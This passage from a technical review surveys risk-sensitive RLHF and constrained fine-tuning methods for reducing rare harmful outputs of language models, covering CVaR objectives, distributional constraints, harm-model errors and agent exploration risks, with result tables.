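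| Task | Model | Before RL | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2 | −2.47 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Film reviews | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | −2.47 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw | GPT-2 | 0.53 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 | 1.15 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The improvements on the two toxicity tasks are several times larger than the variation between runs. The one on film reviews is less certain.

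Text quality seems to fall only slightly. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of positive reviews, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2, and the variety of words in the generated text hardly changed. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward on film reviews from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

However, Chaudhary and colleagues calculated these scores by choosing the worst prompts and averaging the scores of the responses to them, so the results aren't the CVaR of the responses. A model that answers each of these prompts well nine times out of ten and terribly the tenth could still do well on this test.

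Like other CVaR policy gradients, RA-RLHF discards most of its samples. To avoid this, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a separate sampler to produce undesirable outputs more often.

### One model for many tail fractions

With RA-RLHF, a developer who wants a different $\alpha$ must train a new model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a developer can change $\alpha$ after training.

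A second network learns to predict the VaR of the score for each prompt and each $\alpha$ by quantile regression, much like an implicit quantile network. It is close to a distributional critic, but it doesn't take the response as input, so it can't identify which token made a response harmful. The policy also changes with $\alpha$, so the VaR predictions for different values of $\alpha$ apply to different policies.

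The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters. The table compares RA-RLHF models trained for one tail fraction with the adjustable model, which had not trained on $\alpha=0.2$ or $0.8$. It shows the average score of the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses, with higher scores better:

| Training | Harm: worst 20% | Worst 80% | Film reviews: worst 20% | Worst 80% |
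|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed α = 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Fixed α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the harm task, the model trained with $\alpha=0.1$ did about as well as the others or better on both measures, so there was little reason to choose a larger $\alpha$. This is probably because the score measures only harm. If it also measured helpfulness, a small $\alpha$ might lower it. On film reviews, a small $\alpha$ lowered the broader average, but the difference was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.25.

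Liu and colleagues average the CVaR over prompts, while RA-RLHF takes the worst responses across the whole batch. As with the changing layouts in Safety Gym, averaging can hide a few prompts that always get a harmful answer. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't solve the problem of choosing $\alpha$ for a particular use.

### Constraining quantiles and whole distributions

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole cost distribution. Their method, RAD, compares the new policy's cost distribution with that of a reference policy and aims for first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that no quantile of the new policy's cost is higher than the same quantile of the reference policy's. Then the mean, the CVaR at every $\alpha$ and every other spectral measure are no higher either. RAD measures violations with optimal transport,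 which calculates how far one distribution must move to match another, and a designer can give some quantiles more weight. But the standard is relative, so if the worst 1% of the reference policy's responses are very harmful, the new policy's may be equally harmful.

An earlier method, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), addresses a different uncertainty, the error in estimating a model's mean harm from limited data. It uses held-out data to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on the trained model's mean harm, and returns no model if the bound is too high. Because the bound is on the mean, a model can still pass when a small share of its responses are very harmful.

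*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) limits how often fine-tuning on a new task makes a model less safe. It uses supervised learning on a fixed set of prompts with safe answers. For each answer, the degradation $\Delta$ is the drop in its log-probability since fine-tuning began. At most 5% of answers may have a $\Delta$ above 0.1, which is a drop of about 10% in probability.

Counting violations gives no usable gradient, so they replace the count with a ramp and require

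$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(0,\;1+10(\Delta_i-0.1)\big)\le0.05.$$

Each term simplifies to $10\max(0,\Delta_i)$, so the average positive degradation is at most 0.005. The threshold formula used for RePO then limits the CVaR of the degradation at $\alpha=0.05$ to at most $0.005/0.05=0.1$. The method therefore limits the size of the worst degradations as well as their number.

If an ordinary training step would violate this constraint, the algorithm makes the smallest correction that prevents the violation. This roughly doubles the time per step.

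Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method by fine-tuning models on tasks in which half the training examples were harmful. For Qwen-3.5-4B on school mathematics problems, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses from 35% to 64%. Their method kept it at 36%, but accuracy on the problems rose only from 17% to 27%, compared with 63% for ordinary fine-tuning.

The constraint protected the tail less well on the larger Qwen-3.5-9B. A harm classifier estimated the probability that each response was harmful, and the 90th percentile of these probabilities rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the task. Two rival methods kept it at or below 0.81. This is probably because the constraint protects a fixed set of safe answers, while the test measures the model's own responses. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest applying the constraint to those responses in future work.

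### Why few methods use a distributional cost critic

Existing distributional critics for language models predict reward rather than cost. *DVPO* (2025) and *DFPO* (2026) train critics to predict quantiles of future reward. DVPO trains several such predictions and encourages them to agree, which makes their disagreement less useful as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *RiskPO* (2025) applies tail measures to problems with checkable answers, where the tail consists of hard problems rather than harmful responses.

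A distributional cost critic may be less necessary for single responses from a language model than for robots. Each new token is simply added to the text, so for a given prompt all the randomness comes from the model's sampling. Developers can sample hundreds of responses to the same prompt and measure the tail directly, while a real robot can rarely restart from exactly the same state. The harm model also gives only one score per response, so the state doesn't need to track accumulated cost. A critic could still help identify which tokens lead to harm. In a conversation, the user's replies add randomness and costs can accumulate, so more of the methods described earlier become relevant.

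### When the harm model is wrong

Robot benchmarks define cost exactly, but a harm model makes mistakes. The combined harm model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation classified 86% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful responses in 1,000, and the harm model misclassifies 14% of both the harmful and the harmless ones. It flags about 17 harmful responses and 137 harmless ones, so only about one flagged response in nine is harmful. If a method trains on the tenth of responses with the highest harm scores, much of its training data could therefore be false alarms. The highest scores are probably more reliable than this example suggests.

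The harmful responses that the harm model misses are a bigger problem, because training doesn't discourage them. As the policy learns to avoid high scores, these missed responses make up a growing share of the remaining harm. RePO's results are consistent with this. On Alpaca-7B, the share of unsafe responses fell by a factor of 14 according to the harm model used in training, but by less than 3 according to GPT-4. The two evaluations used partly different prompts, which may explain some of the gap.

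A second evaluator can reveal such errors. Liu and colleagues had a separate language model rate the responses, and its ratings broadly agreed with their main results. They also suggest having people score several responses to each prompt and averaging the worst scores, which would measure the tail without relying on a harm model.

### Text in a test environment and actions on real systems

Harmful text does little damage during fine-tuning if it goes only to the harm model and human labellers. As with a robot trained in a simulator, harm from the finished model then matters much more than harm during training, and developers can deliberately look for bad outputs, as Dai and colleagues did with their provocative prompts.

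This changes if the model learns while acting on real systems. An agent that manages files on a company's live server could delete them during training, and RA-RLHF would learn from the mistake only after the files were gone. None of the fine-tuning methods above limits the harm from such exploration. Entesari and Fazlyab's method applies its constraint at every update, but small batches can still let violations through, and keeping a set of written answers likely doesn't ensure the agent's actions are safe. Such an agent would need a copy of the system to practise on, or limits on its actions like those RACER and COX-Q place on exploration.
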